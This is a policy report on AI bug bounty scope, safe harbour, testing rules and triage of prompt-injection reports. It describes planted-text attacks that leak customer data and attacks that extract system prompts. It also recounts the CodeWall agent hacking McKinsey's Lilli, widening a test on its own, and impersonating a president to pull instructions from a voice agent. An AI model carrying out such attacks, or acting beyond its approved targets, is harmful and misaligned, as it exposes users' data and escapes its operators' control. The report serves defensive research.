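Anthropic's current public policy dates from 7 May 2026, when the company closed its unpaid disclosure programme and directed all reports to the paid one (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic limits the bounty to flaws in infrastructure and code, and excludes "issues related to model content and responses". The policy does not mention prompt injection, but it covers ways to bypass the permission prompt that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows before running a command. Anthropic welcomes those reports but warns that it will probably close many as duplicates because it is already working on a broader fix.

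A researcher can report a bypassed permission prompt if planted text makes Claude Code run a command without asking. But if planted text makes Claude send private data through a tool the user has already approved, no permission prompt has been bypassed, and a strict reader might call the result a model response. Adding one sentence to the scope would settle whether the second case is covered.

| Programme and date | Qualifying harm | Who must be harmed | Products | Main exclusions |
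|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first AI criteria, October 2023 | Hidden injection that changes an account or assets, or injection that affects decisions about users | The victim user | Google's generative AI products | Jailbreaks, false answers, system prompts with nothing sensitive in them |
| Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, October 2025 | Rogue actions, data theft, lasting manipulation, phishing, model theft and others | A user, or Google | Search, Gemini, Workspace and other AI products, in three tiers | Jailbreaks, direct injection, other content issues |
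| Microsoft, consumer Copilot, revised April 2026 | A security impact of moderate severity or above | Someone other than the attacker | Copilot on the web, in Edge and Windows, on phones and in two messaging apps | Attacker-only injection, leaked system prompts, content issues |
| Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot, February to March 2026 | A security impact of important or critical severity | Someone other than the attacker | Copilot in Outlook, Word, Teams and other business apps | As for consumer Copilot, plus insecure user-created agents and issues settled by documentation |
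| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | A hijacked agent that acts harmfully or leaks data | The agent's user, or OpenAI | Browser, ChatGPT Agent and similar products | Jailbreaks, harmless content bypasses; excess permissions go to the security programme |
| Meta, Muse, September 2026 | Successful prompt injection, among other flaws | One user is enough | Muse | Meta's general rules exclude social engineering, denial of service and most third-party apps |
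| 0DIN, April 2026 | Unauthorised reading, writing or execution | Not specified | Named agents and apps from other companies | Output-only attacks, which go to the models scope |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code, including bypassed permission prompts | Not specified | Anthropic's systems, including Claude Code | Jailbreaks, model content, effects of automatically accepted edits |

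### The case for and against each exclusion

Google has given the fullest defence of excluding jailbreaks. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, so the harm is hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. And any model may have an unlimited supply of them. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) add in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the feedback button inside a product records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem.

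The points about duplicates and unlimited supply apply equally to planted text, which Google does pay for, so the exclusion depends on the claim about harm. But a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon could harm anyone, even though it happens in the attacker's own session. OpenAI and Anthropic accept this in practice. OpenAI runs private campaigns on biological risks, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, which work whatever the user asks for. The narrow target should also make duplicates easier to sort out. A company whose chatbot only discusses household products and delivery dates can reasonably exclude jailbreaks, as long as it gives people somewhere else to report them.

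Whether to exclude leaked system prompts is less clear. Microsoft excludes attacks that aim to leak any part of one. The usual reasoning is that developers should never put secrets in a prompt, since the model may repeat them. Developers do it anyway, so a company that excludes all prompt leaks may never learn that its chatbot is revealing a password. Attackers can also use a leaked prompt to plan a more serious attack, as Microsoft's own red team found. Google's 2023 rule covers the password because it pays for leaks that contain something sensitive. It doesn't pay for a leak that only helps an attacker plan, but a researcher can include the leak in a report of the full attack.

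The exclusion of injection that harms only the attacker is the easiest to defend, since a bounty exists to protect people from attackers. But Microsoft's wording is too narrow, because it requires an impact on "users other than the attacker". If a customer talks a shop's chatbot into granting a refund they aren't owed, the shop loses money but no other user is harmed. OpenAI's rule about its own website and Google's rule about unauthorised use of server features both take harm to the company into account. Programmes also need to judge a report by the harm a real attack would do. A careful researcher will own both the attacker's and the victim's accounts in a demonstration, and a hurried triager could easily conclude that nobody else was affected.

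Microsoft's exclusion of insecure agents built by users follows the same logic as AWS's refusal to add a check to Strands. Microsoft can't repair every badly built agent, and the customer chose which tools to connect. Anthropic similarly holds users responsible for what happens after they let Claude Code edit files without asking, even if other software on the machine then runs those files. But builders tend to keep the default settings. If a platform's defaults let an agent read mail from strangers and send replies, thousands of customers will make the same mistake, and most of them have no bounty programme to receive the report. A fairer rule would exclude flaws that the builder introduced but accept those that come from the default settings or from a safety control that doesn't work as the vendor describes.

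Microsoft's business programme also doesn't pay for problems that the company addresses by changing only the documentation. ITPro quotes OpenAI making a related point, that its programme rewards bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". Without some such limit, researchers could claim money for every unclear help page. But the vendor decides how to respond after reading the report, so it can answer a serious problem with a warning and avoid both the repair and the bounty. Anthropic offers a discretionary $100 for reports that lead it to document a security risk. This acknowledges the work but is too little to justify spending a week on an agent. A company could remove the bad incentive by basing the reward on the harm the researcher demonstrated, whichever remedy it then chooses.

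### How many programmes cover AI

HackerOne (2025) counted 1,121 customer programmes with AI in scope in 2025, a rise of 270% in a year, and announced that valid reports of prompt injection had risen by 540%. However, *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, a post by Williams on HackerOne's site, describes the programme count as including those that had AI in scope or had a valid AI report, so some of them may never have written a rule about AI.

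The latest figures are hard to reconcile with these. In a November interview with Help Net Security, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that the number of programmes with AI in scope had doubled in two years (*What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, 2026). But a 270% rise to 1,121 implies about 300 programmes in 2024, and doubling that gives only about 600. HackerOne has probably changed what it counts, since otherwise hundreds of programmes would have dropped AI during a boom in AI products.

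Valid AI reports grew 222% over two years, according to HackerOne (2026), which had previously announced growth of 210% for the first year alone. If the two figures use the same measure, growth in the second year was about 4%. The 2026 summary gives no new figure for prompt injection, but it highlights leaked system prompts, up 557%, and misinformation, up 455%. Many of HackerOne's customers apparently accept these kinds of report as valid, although Microsoft won't pay for them.

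HackerOne has a commercial interest in this subject, since it runs bounty programmes for a fee and sells a service called Agentic Prompt Injection Testing. Its growth rates for particular flaws come without the underlying counts, and a category that starts with a handful of reports can easily grow by 500%. The figures do support the modest conclusion that hundreds of programmes on this one platform now deal with AI reports in some form.

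### A model scope clause

Most of those programmes belong to companies that don't build language models. The clause below, for the online shop's chatbot, covers only what qualifies. Permission to test, rules of conduct and reward amounts belong elsewhere in the programme's rules.

> **Our shopping assistant**
>
> 1. *Attacker.* The attack must start from an ordinary customer or seller account, or from text that an outsider can put where the assistant will read it, such as a product review. Attacks that need staff access or the victim's password do not qualify.
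> 2. *Victim.* The attack must harm another customer, a seller or the shop. An answer that only the attacker sees does not qualify unless it reveals something the attacker has no right to know.
> 3. *Tools.* The attacker must use the assistant to read, change, send or do something they have no right to. This covers order lookup, review reading, messages to sellers, any tool we add later, and data that leaves through a link or image in an answer.
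> 4. *Model version.* The attack must work on the live assistant on the day you report it. Your report must include the time and the conversation ID. A later change of model will not disqualify it.
> 5. *Approval clicks.* The victim may use the assistant in any normal way. If the attack needs the victim to approve an action, it qualifies only if the approval screen hid or misdescribed that action.
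> 6. *Special cases.* Leaked instructions qualify only if they contain a secret or personal data. A weakness in our supplier's model qualifies if it causes harm through our assistant. A valid report earns a reward even if we respond by changing only our documentation. The rules in force on the day you report apply.

The clause doesn't use the term "prompt injection", which readers easily take to cover too much or too little, as press coverage of Google's rules showed. Anthropic's policy also omits the term, but doesn't make clear whether planted text counts. Here the first item explicitly mentions a planted review. It also covers an attacker who logs in and asks for someone else's order, so the shop can use one clause for both hijackings and missing permission checks, and its triagers can separate the two after a report arrives. OpenAI needs two programmes because it has two teams, but the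 shop may have only one engineer.

This scope names the shop as a possible victim, which Microsoft's wording leaves out, so the undeserved refund qualifies. It also makes an exception for answers that reveal information, because a stolen delivery address may appear only on the attacker's screen.

The item on tools uses 0DIN's idea of reading, writing and executing. Tools added later are in scope automatically, because companies connect new tools faster than they update their rules, and a new tool is where a researcher is most likely to find a missing check. Links and images need their own mention because they can carry data out without a tool call, as in Thacker's email example. The item leaves out a planted review that only makes the chatbot recommend one seller's kettles. The shop should want to know about that too, but it will have trouble proving harm or deciding when it has fixed the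 problem, so a content complaint is the better route at first.

Microsoft requires an attack to work on the latest version of the product, which is reasonable for software that the customer installs. The shop's customers can't choose which model they talk to, and the supplier may replace it overnight. A researcher who reports a working attack shouldn't lose the bounty because the model changed afterwards. The shop will occasionally pay for an attack that no longer works, but the check that would have stopped it is probably still missing, and another wording may succeed against the new model.

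Approval clicks are the hardest item to get right. If the screen reads "Send your home address to this seller?" and the customer agrees, the check worked, and a reward for the report would be payment for a customer's mistake. If the screen reads only "Continue?", the customer had no real chance to refuse, so the report should qualify for payment. This rule gives the shop a reason to write honest approval screens, but also a temptation to ask for approval so often that customers stop reading. The shop should therefore invite reports of customers approving harmful actions out of habit, even though it doesn't promise to pay for them.

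The special-case rule on suppliers differs from Microsoft's practice of sending flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. The shop can't retrain the model, but it can stop the assistant from sending addresses to sellers not involved in the order. The last sentence follows Anthropic, which judges a report by the policy in force when the researcher disclosed the flaw. Without that promise, a company could read a report and then exclude the flaw it describes.

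## Setting rules for safe and lawful testing

The model clause covers what the shop will pay for, but not how researchers may look for it. A researcher testing the customer-number flaw chooses which account to open, but one who plants text may have no idea who will read it. If someone tests the shop's chatbot by posting a hidden instruction in a public review of a kettle, the next customer who asks about the kettle could have their home address sent to the researcher's seller account.

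Agents also use tools that belong to companies outside the programme. A hijacked assistant might send mail through one firm's servers and open a ticket in another's ticketing system. It might also reveal a working password, which anyone who sees it can use until the owner changes it.

### Rules for the test itself

The most important rule is that researchers should own both the attacker's account and the victim's account. Meta's *Terms & conditions* require the owner's written consent before a researcher interacts with any other account, even to demonstrate that a flaw is worse than it looks. Microsoft encourages researchers to create test accounts and trial tenants (a tenant is one customer's separate area of a cloud service). Testing a business assistant usually requires a whole test tenant, because the assistant can read files and mail that colleagues share.

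Test accounts should carry a label that helps staff who spot an attack in the logs to recognise it as research. Microsoft, for example, asks Copilot researchers to put "MSOBB" in the account or tenant name where possible, though it reserves the right to interrupt any attack, including valid tests. Criminals can copy a label, so staff should check who owns the account before they dismiss an alert.

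The victim's account should contain dummy secrets, because an invented password that turns up in the attacker's inbox proves the theft as well as a real one would. Microsoft forbids researchers to retrieve or use anyone else's credentials, including those that have already leaked. A researcher who captures a real key may be tempted to test whether it works, which would be a second intrusion.

Microsoft's rules of engagement forbid harming the service for other users but have no specific provision for planted text. A programme for agents needs such a provision. Testing a mail assistant is easy, because the researcher can send the email to their own second account. The shop's reviews are public, so the shop should set up a hidden product page that only labelled accounts can see. Even there, the researcher should plant only a harmless instruction, such as one to send the dummy password to the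 other test account, and remove it afterwards.

Deciding when a test should stop is harder. Microsoft bans any use of a flaw beyond the first proof of concept, including exploring internal networks or moving to other systems. But one success against an agent may be luck, so the researcher has to repeat the attack, partly to meet OpenAI's reliability threshold. A programme can therefore permit repeats between the researcher's own accounts but require a full stop as soon as anyone else's data appears. The researcher should also watch the agent and be able to halt it, because it may make several tool calls before anyone reacts.

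If researchers come across other people's data, Meta and Microsoft give them almost the same instructions: stop, tell the company, delete the data, acknowledge the access in the report and share nothing. Meta also asks for a full description of the data, which should help it work out who was affected. Agents leave copies in places such as the chat history, the assistant's memory and the logs of any AI tool used to write the report, so the deletion rule should mention all of these.

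### Tools that belong to someone else

OpenAI requires all testing of MCP risks to comply with the terms of service of any third parties. Suppose a researcher connects ChatGPT to a project-tracking company's MCP server and wants to plant instructions in a project note. If the company's terms prohibit security testing or malicious content, the researcher can't do this, even in a project that nobody else can open, and even with OpenAI's permission.

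The researcher can still write an MCP server, run open-source software on their own machine, or pick a service whose own bounty programme allows the test. These substitutes will reveal many flaws in the agent, but they may miss a flaw that depends on how one popular service formats its data. An attacker who ignores the terms of service could still find it. A vendor could help researchers find such flaws by providing imitations of the services its users connect most often, or by arranging permission with the companies that run them.

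### What safe harbour covers

A safe harbour mainly gives researchers the company's authorisation, which matters because hacking laws punish unauthorised access. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, with terms updated on 20 November 2026, treat research that follows the rules as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law. They also waive claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which restricts breaking technical locks on software. Meta makes similar promises. Both companies set aside conflicting terms of service as far as the research requires.

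HackerOne has offered its customers a standard safe harbour for ordinary security research since 2022, and added a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). The older text protects people looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not describe someone studying unintended outputs or ways around a model's safety training. The new version covers such work but leaves a programme's scope unchanged, according to HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*. A researcher could therefore have legal protection for testing a jailbreak and still earn nothing for it. New programmes get the older safe harbour by default but have to opt in to the AI version.

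| | Microsoft, November 2026 | Meta, undated | HackerOne's AI version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it authorises | Research consistent with the bounty rules | Testing of products in scope, but not deliberate access to other people's data | Good-faith research on AI systems the adopting company owns or controls |
| Who judges the researcher's conduct | Microsoft alone | Meta alone | Both sides should try to agree, then look to best practice |
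| If a third party takes legal action | Microsoft will make it known that the researcher complied | Meta will tell the public or the court that it authorised the work | The company supports the researcher |

The main disagreement is over who judges good faith. Microsoft and Meta keep that decision for themselves, although Microsoft gives weight to whether the researcher asked first. HackerOne argues that a company should not decide alone and should not withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne's position is fairer to researchers, who have to rely on the promise of protection before they know what they will find. But HackerOne doesn't say who would settle a dispute, so a company could still refuse to agree.

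None of the three can bind anyone else. An online shop can promise not to sue over its chatbot, but the company that supplies the model can still close the researcher's account, and a customer whose address leaked can still complain to the police. Microsoft offers some help by refusing to pass a report's contents to an affected third party unless that party promises in writing not to take legal action. It also won't reveal the researcher's identity without permission, but it warns that a court could order it to hand over information.

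### The law, and what AI researchers want

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the CFAA for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop recounts. This policy applies to federal prosecutors and doesn't change the Act or stop a company from suing, so researchers still need a safe harbour.

British researchers have less protection. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no defence for good-faith research. In May 2026 the government announced that it would reform the Act through a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites people briefed on the plans, who said the new defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, by British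 nationals with an accreditation that about 300 people hold. These researchers would have to do the work personally and stop as soon as they identified a flaw, before confirming that it was real. The plans didn't address AI agents. The bill was still forthcoming that summer, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*.

The stopping rule would be particularly awkward for agent research, because a single odd response proves very little. Portugal's 2025 law is more generous. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026) reports that the law protects researchers who act only to find flaws, report them immediately, avoid harmful methods, and delete any data within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

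AI researchers also worry about losing their accounts. In an open letter in March 2024, they asked AI companies to protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits and account suspensions. That June, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that companies discourage such work by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose safety flaws. Others have asked the US Copyright Office to extend an exemption for security research to AI safety research. HackerOne's framework meets part of the open letter's request by exempting researchers from restrictive terms of service. A programme should also promise to restore any test account that its abuse filters suspend, because a researcher who sends a hundred prompt injections will look like an attacker.

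### The CodeWall cases

CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, published two cases in March 2026 in which an AI agent carried out the tests. Its *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes an attack on Lilli, the consulting firm's internal assistant, that did not involve tricking a model. The agent suggested the target itself, citing McKinsey's public disclosure policy. It found 22 places where Lilli's servers accepted requests without a login, and used one of them to run commands on the database. It then used a missing ownership check to read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall claims that the agent could read and change the whole production database within two hours, including 46.5 million chat messages and Lilli's system prompts.

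McKinsey confirmed the flaw and fixed it within a day, but said its forensic review had found no unauthorised access to client data. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), security analyst Edward Kiledjian considers the attack plausible but its claimed impact unproven, and points out that CodeWall never separates the records its agent could have reached from those it opened or copied. Kiledjian also doubts that CodeWall had permission to run the test. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) places the test within McKinsey's disclosure programme on HackerOne, but that programme covers only designated systems, and nobody has shown that Lilli was one of them.

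CodeWall's claim that it accessed only the minimum needed to confirm and assess the flaws is hard to accept given its own account. The agent wrote "WOW!" in its reasoning when the first real employee identifier appeared, then continued until it had measured the full scale of the exposure. Under Microsoft's or Meta's rules, it should have stopped at that first identifier.

The other target was Jack & Jill, a London recruitment startup whose voice agent, Jack, talks to job candidates. *AI vs AI* describes how CodeWall's agent combined four flaws, including a test login left switched on and a missing role check, to become an administrator of a company account. The agent demonstrated this on CodeWall's own account, as a careful human researcher would.

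The agent then discovered that the voice system gave out connection details without a login, so it extended the test by talking to Jack in synthetic speech. CodeWall says nobody prompted it to do this. Over 28 rounds it moved from ordinary candidate questions to attempts to extract Jack's instructions. At one point it posed as Donald Trump, claimed to have bought the company for $500 million and demanded all its data. Jack addressed it as "Mr. President" but refused. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* notes that all these details come from CodeWall and that nobody has published an independent verification.

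CodeWall does not mention getting permission from Jack & Jill. According to its timeline, the agent started on 28 February and the startup's chief executive received the report on 5 March, four days after CodeWall had documented the voice findings. Jack & Jill fixed the takeover flaw within an hour of hearing about it, and the conversation with Jack seems to have hurt nobody. But if the company had not agreed to the test, good faith would be no defence under the Computer Misuse Act. The reported reform wouldn't help either, because the test went far beyond scanning.

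### A rule for automated testers

Most existing rules on automation deal with its output. Microsoft requires researchers to verify AI-assisted findings and can remove people who send many reports that no human has checked. It says much less about what an agent may do during a test, though it does ban excessive traffic. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an automated testing tool, argues that such tools must now follow written conduct rules as well as find bugs, and that published papers on testing agents ignore this. The shop could add the following rule.

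> A named person must choose the automated tester's target, start the test and answer for everything the tester does. The tester may use only the accounts, addresses and tools on a list that this person has checked against our scope, and software outside the model must enforce the list. If the tester finds a system that is not on the list, it must pause until the person has confirmed that our rules cover it. If the rules are unclear, the person must ask us. The tester must stop when it finds data or a credential that does not belong to the test accounts, and it may not open further records to measure the damage. It must keep within our request limit and must not contact or impersonate any real person. The named person must be able to stop the tester at once, and must keep a log of its actions for us, with any captured data removed.

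Software outside the model has to enforce the list of permitted targets, because the tester is also an AI agent and planted text could direct it to attack someone else's systems.

CodeWall's agent was effective partly because it connected small flaws in different places, and pausing for a person to approve each new system will slow that down. But the pause applies only when the tester leaves the approved list. If Jack & Jill had put its login service and company accounts on such a list, the agent could have demonstrated the whole takeover without interruption, but would have had to ask before speaking to Jack.

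## Screening reports and reproducing agent behaviour

Automated testers both find flaws and write reports, and several programmes now receive more reports than they can read. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty programme, which covers software that Google publishes for anyone to use, such as the programming language Go. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's reason: "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". Google had already warned about invented and trivial bugs in March (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). Google plans to give an update in early 2027.

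The pause affects reports about agents less than one would expect from the headlines. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google still directs reports of flaws in open-source projects closely linked to its AI products to its AI or Cloud programmes. A researcher who gets Gemini to forward a victim's mail can report it as before. Researchers can probably still report a flaw like the forged confirmation in Google's Agent Development Kit too.

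According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company's main programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, because researchers now use AI agents both to find flaws and to write them up. Many duplicates describe real flaws, so a filter that catches invented bugs won't remove them.

The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, have had both problems. They ran a bounty through HackerOne from April 2019 until 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a post on the blog daniel.haxx.se, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg called the decision to end it an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". Since then, reports have gone to GitHub without payment, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. But a later post on daniel.haxx.se describes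 a "high quality chaos" that began around March. Ending payments may have deterred some people who sent junk, but the developers still had many reports to handle.

HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, in April 2026. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) explains that AI had sped up reporting beyond what the recipients could assess and fix. Intel has also suspended its bounty. Experts suspect the same cause, but Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* notes that Intel has not confirmed it.

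Most of these reports concerned ordinary code, where a triager can follow the steps and see whether the program misbehaves. Reports of hijacked agents are harder to screen. If the attack fails when the triager tries it, the researcher's AI tool may have invented it, or the attack may be real but work only one time in ten.

### What each filter wrongly rejects

A company can ask researchers to prove their attack in a test environment before anyone reads the report. An online shop, for example, could build a copy of its site with fake customers, hide a random secret in one customer's account, and automatically check whether the secret reaches the attacker. A report of an invented flaw can't pass this test, however well written it is.

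But the copy has to match the live product, and agents have many parts that can differ. An attack may depend on an old conversation in the assistant's memory or on another company's tool, and it may fail in a copy that has neither. If the shop forgets to switch on the live safeguards in its copy, it could also pay for attacks that the live product would have blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document in which it publishes its tests of the model, reports that attacks on an agent using a web browser succeeded in 2.64% of attempts with the safeguards off and in none with the strongest safeguards on.

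Filtering by reporter history takes less work. A programme can read reports from established researchers first and make newcomers wait, or turn them away. But it will then lose good reports from first-time reporters, which matters because the field is so new that somebody may know a great deal about language models and have no bounty record. Filtering this way also does little about duplicates from experienced people with good tools. Limiting how many reports a newcomer may have open at once would be fairer than a ban.

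Automated replay takes more work to build. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the security firm Gray Swan tested a model this way. Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents at work, restarted each one at the point where the agent meets the planted text, and checked whether the model carried out the attacker's goal in its next turn. A bounty programme could do the same with a reported conversation, so the triager wouldn't have to rebuild an inbox. But this test would miss an attack that needs several turns, and the technical report warns that a recording can produce unexpected behaviour when a different model continues it.

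Whether a vendor can reproduce an attack depends heavily on the model it tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weaker models rarely worked on more robust ones. A vendor that tests a report on a newer, more robust model may therefore reject an attack that still works on the model its customers use.

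A replay must also present the planted text at the right step of the agent's task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment with 20 scenarios, in which the same kind of planted text appeared at different steps. Between the first step and the third, each step of delay cut the attack's odds of success by about two thirds. A triager who puts the planted email at the bottom of a long inbox could easily miss an attack that works when the email comes first.

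A person or an automated filter then has to decide whether each replay succeeded. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judging methods to the same 14,560 agent runs. The first and second methods gave similar numbers of full successes (819 and 772) but very different numbers of partial successes (298 and 1,060). In another 21.6% of runs, the planted text reached the model but there was too little evidence to count even a partial success under the first method. An automated filter should pass only clear outcomes, such as a message sent to the wrong address, and send the rest to a person.

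For a company that runs its own agent, the best way to screen reports may be to check its logs. The triager looks up the conversation the researcher names and checks whether the tool call happened. This takes minutes and works even if the attack never succeeds again. It fails where the company has no record, for example when a coding agent runs on the user's own computer, or when data leaves through an image that the victim's browser loads. 0DIN can't use this method either, because it buys reports of flaws in other companies' products and can't see their logs.

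### When a model reads the reports

A company with thousands of bug reports may want a model to read them first. Bug reports are untrusted text, so a triage assistant that can also search the report database and reply to researchers has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta". A hidden instruction in one report could make the assistant include details of unfixed flaws from other reports in its reply.

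An honest researcher might cause the same trouble by accident, because a good report of a hijacking usually includes the text that did it.

The triage model should see one report at a time and have no tools for sending messages, closing reports or approving payments. A hidden instruction in a report could still make the model rate that report highly, which would waste some of a human reviewer's time. A person should also check a random sample of the reports that the model marks as worthless. The replay system runs attacks on purpose, so it should contain only dummy data and have no connection to real mailboxes or customers.

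### The evidence a report needs

| Evidence | What the triager can learn from it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation ID and time | Which session to look up | The researcher |
| The model that gave each answer | Which model to use in a repeat | The company, and sometimes the researcher |
| Connected tools, permissions and safety settings | What the agent could do, and which checks were on | Both |
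| Where the planted text was, and when the agent read it | Whether an outsider could put it there, and where a replay should start | Both |
| Approval prompts, and what the user clicked | Whether the victim had a fair chance to refuse | The researcher, from a screen recording |
| Tool calls and server logs | Whether the action really happened | The company |
| The result of every run, including failures | How reliable the attack is | The researcher |

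The conversation ID is the most useful item a researcher can supply, because the company can use it to find much of the other information it needs. Microsoft asks for it in every Copilot report, and researchers can get it by typing a short command into the chat. Microsoft pays $20,000 for a critical access-control flaw in Copilot if the report is high-quality and $6,000 if it is low-quality.

Researchers often don't know which model they attacked. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1 because it looks like a cyberattack, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This affected one of Anthropic's own tests, in which an automated attacker from Gray Swan planted text for a coding agent. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. The attacks succeeded against it 9.77% of the time, but never in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. A researcher who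 had selected Fable 5.1 would naturally have attributed the successful attacks to that model.

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still passes blocked requests to older models, but early testing showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An attack on Opus 4.8 might therefore seem to stop working after the update only because fewer requests reach that model.

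Settings are easy to get wrong too. Gray Swan, a specialist firm, found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking", meaning that the model answers without first reasoning at length, had used thinking because a default setting had changed. Bounty hunters can make the same mistake, so the triager should take the settings from the company's records where possible and treat the researcher's description as a guide.

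### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI requires a hijacking to work at least half the time, but it did not specify a number of runs when it announced the rule. With few runs, the result depends heavily on luck.

Suppose a researcher tries an attack 10 times, each time in a new conversation, and it works 6 times. That looks like a pass. But an attack with a true success rate of 40% could easily produce the same result. A Wilson interval shows how wide the uncertainty is. For k successes in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

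(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 successes in 10 runs, this gives a range of about 31% to 83%. For 60 successes in 100 runs, the range is 50% to 69%. So a researcher whose attack works 60% of the time may need about 100 runs to show convincingly that it meets the rule.

A test of ten runs can also produce the wrong result. An attack that works half the time meets OpenAI's rule, but has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than 5 times in 10 runs. An attack that works only 30% of the time has a 15% chance of succeeding at least 5 times. If the researcher does three sets of ten runs and reports only the best, that chance rises to 39%. A programme with a threshold should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, ask for all the results, and do more runs itself when a result is close.

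The main argument for a high threshold is the time it takes to check reports. If an attack works half the time, a triager who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. If it works 5% of the time, the triager needs 59 runs for a 95% chance. A team with a long queue can't do that for every report. The threshold also screens out reports from people and AI tools that submit as soon as they see one strange response.

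An attacker doesn't need to be that reliable, however. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so an attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. If the assistant in each inbox reads it and the attack works 5% of the time, about 50 people lose their mail. OpenAI's rule would exclude that attack but accept one that works 60% of the time and can reach only one person.

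Repeated attempts carry some risk for the attacker, since someone may notice each failure. A low success rate is therefore more reassuring when the target is one careful person than when it is a large crowd.

It is also easier to check an unreliable attack by testing the harness separately from the model. With the planted review, the model makes the harmful tool call in some runs and not in others, but the harness handles that call almost the same way each time. Once the shop's engineer has found the call in the logs, they can send it to a test copy of the harness and see whether any check blocks it. If none does, the missing check will show up in every test, whether the review triggers the call in half of all attempts or one in fifty.

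So the shop doesn't need a 50% rule. It can open a case when it confirms one harmful success in its logs, then ask for 20 fresh runs to help judge how urgent the problem is. OpenAI has far more users and presumably far more reports, which makes some threshold easier to justify. It could still make an exception for attacks that an outsider can send to many people at once.

### How often attacks succeed

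Measured attack success rates were mostly low by late 2026, but they vary widely with the test. One of the most useful sources is a benchmark Gray Swan built from attacks in its public competitions. The version in Anthropic's September system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from an earlier version in July. The table shows an attacker's chance of success within a given number of attempts.

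| Model | Version of the test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | Not given | Not given | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Not given | Not given | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | July | Not given | Not given | 16.5% |
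| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | Not given | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | Not given | Not given | 43.9% |

Figures from the two versions aren't comparable. Opus 5's figure rose from 2.0% to 4.8% in two months, presumably because the September results include nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. Most other developers' models scored between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts in September. Anthropic publishes these comparisons and has an obvious interest in them, though Gray Swan runs the benchmark.

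The table also shows that the simple formula for repeated tries can overestimate an attacker's success. If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts about 38% of the time, but the measured figure is 20%. Some tasks probably resist nearly every attack while others fail within a few attempts, so further attempts help less than the average suggests. A researcher who has found one of the weak tasks will see a much higher success rate than the benchmark average.

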